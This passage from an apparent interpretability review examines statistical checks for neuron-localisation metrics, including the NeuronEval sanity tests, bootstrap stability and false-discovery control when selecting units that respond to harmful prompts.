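For integrated gradients, which need no second group of prompts, a researcher can shuffle the answers. In a multiple-choice arithmetic dataset, each question would get a random letter as its "correct" answer. A neuron that helps the model choose the right letter would raise the random letter's score on some questions and lower it on others, so its average effect would be near zero. A neuron that promotes all four letters would keep its high attribution score. In the earlier example, where 60 of the 100 located neurons served the answer format, those 60 should reappear with shuffled answers.

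### Two sanity checks for a metric

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests the metrics that researchers use to judge a description of a neuron, such as "responds to pets". It puts 18 metrics, drawn from earlier work and standard statistics, into one framework called NeuronEval. Each metric is a function of two lists, one recording how active the neuron is on each input and the other recording whether each input fits the description.

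Their example is a neuron that is active on pictures of dogs and cats, tested on six pictures of animals, three of them pets. If the metric is the share of activating pictures that fit the description, "animal" and "pet" both get a perfect score. If it is the share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron, "dog" and "pet" both do. The Jaccard index is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

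The two checks generalise this example. The Missing Labels Test makes a correct description too narrow by removing a random half of its labels. The Extra Labels Test makes the description too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 metrics passed: the Jaccard index, the F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable.

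One of the metrics that failed, the difference between a neuron's mean activation on inputs with and without a concept, is also the simplest attribution score. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on the 2 per cent of texts that contain digits, and 0 on all others. For the label "contains digits", the difference is 10. If half of those texts are arithmetic problems, the mean activation outside the label "arithmetic" is still only 0.1, so the difference for that label is 9.9. The score therefore hardly distinguishes an arithmetic neuron from one that also responds to phone numbers, whereas the Jaccard index would fall from 1 to 0.5.

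The Jaccard index passes the checks when one of the two lists is correct. Cohesiveness compares two located sets that may both be wrong, and separability treats a low index as good, so neither inherits the result. The same kind of check can be applied to them by damaging the located sets. Suppose two arithmetic sets of 100 neurons share 60, and each shares 20 with a recall set of 100. The table shows what happens if a researcher alters every set in the same way:

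| Change to every set | Cohesiveness | Separability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Remove a random half | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Add 100 random neurons | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Add the same 100 always-on neurons | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Add 100 answer-format neurons, the same for both arithmetic sets but different for recall | 0.67 | 0.95 |

If the original neurons were correct, all four changes make the located sets worse. Separability still rises in three of the four cases, including when half the correct neurons are missing. Cohesiveness falls when the errors are random but rises when they are consistent. Reporting both scores would reveal the first three changes, because each makes one score worse. The fourth change improves both scores, although it makes half of every set wrong.

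### Sets of answers instead of one answer

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) addresses the uncertainty that comes from a limited sample of inputs. Its method looks for a neuron's best description on repeated bootstrap samples of the inputs, then returns a set of descriptions with a guaranteed probability of containing the right one, much as a confidence interval gives a range of values.

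The simplest equivalent for a located set would be to report how often each neuron is selected across bootstrap samples. Suppose 50 neurons are selected every time and another 500 are selected independently in 10 per cent of samples. A typical located set then has 100 neurons, and two such sets share about 55, for a J of 0.38. Sets in which every neuron is moderately unstable could give the same J. The selection frequencies would show that half of each set is stable and the other half is nearly arbitrary.

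The coverage guarantee doesn't carry over automatically, because there are far more possible sets of neurons than descriptions in any list. New samples from a dataset also share its faults, such as a common answer format.

### False discoveries among a million neurons

Testing a million neurons separately produces many false positives. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, tried to limit these when looking for neurons that respond to harmful requests. They recorded activations on 200 harmful prompts and 200 benign ones. Like Behrouzi and colleagues, they counted gᵢ · x and uᵢ · x as separate units, which gives 1,060,864 in Qwen2.5-7B. If none of these units were related to harm, a test at the usual 5 per cent level would still select about 53,000.

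They kept units with a higher average on harmful prompts and calculated a t-statistic for each, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did for language. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of all m units from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k / m

The first k units pass. If k is 10,000, for example, the threshold is about 0.00047, and at most 500 of the million units should fall below it by chance, which is 5 per cent of those selected. The expected share of false discoveries is therefore at most 5 per cent under the procedure's assumptions, which restrict how the tests may depend on one another.

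A third filter removes units that are also active on ordinary questions. With μ for the average activation on each kind of prompt,

ρ = (μ on exam questions − μ on benign prompts) / (μ on harmful prompts − μ on benign prompts)

A unit with averages of 1 on benign prompts, 5 on harmful ones and 3.5 on exam questions has a ρ of 0.63, so the method discards it, as it does any unit above 0.5. The exam questions come from MMLU, so the filter can't detect units that matter for tasks MMLU doesn't cover. Like the recurrence penalty of Chen, Dejl and Toni, the filter also means that the selected units are separable partly because of how they were chosen.

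The significance test excludes few units because, as Zhao and colleagues concede, harmful and benign prompts differ statistically on almost every unit. With 200 prompts of each kind, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations gives a t-statistic of 3. If activations follow bell curves, such a unit would be more active on a random harmful prompt than on a random benign one only 58 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues therefore rank the remaining units by this probability, the AUROC, and keep a fixed number, such as the top 2,500, so in practice the cutoff decides which units count as safety neurons.

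The units at the top of that ranking are very unlikely to be statistical accidents. But a "false discovery" here means a unit whose average doesn't really differ between the HarmBench prompts and the Alpaca prompts. A unit that responds to differences in length or phrasing therefore counts as a true discovery, even if it plays no part in refusal. Running the same selection on two collections of harmless prompts with different styles would help measure this problem. If nearly every unit differed there too, passing the test would be very weak evidence that a unit responds to harm.
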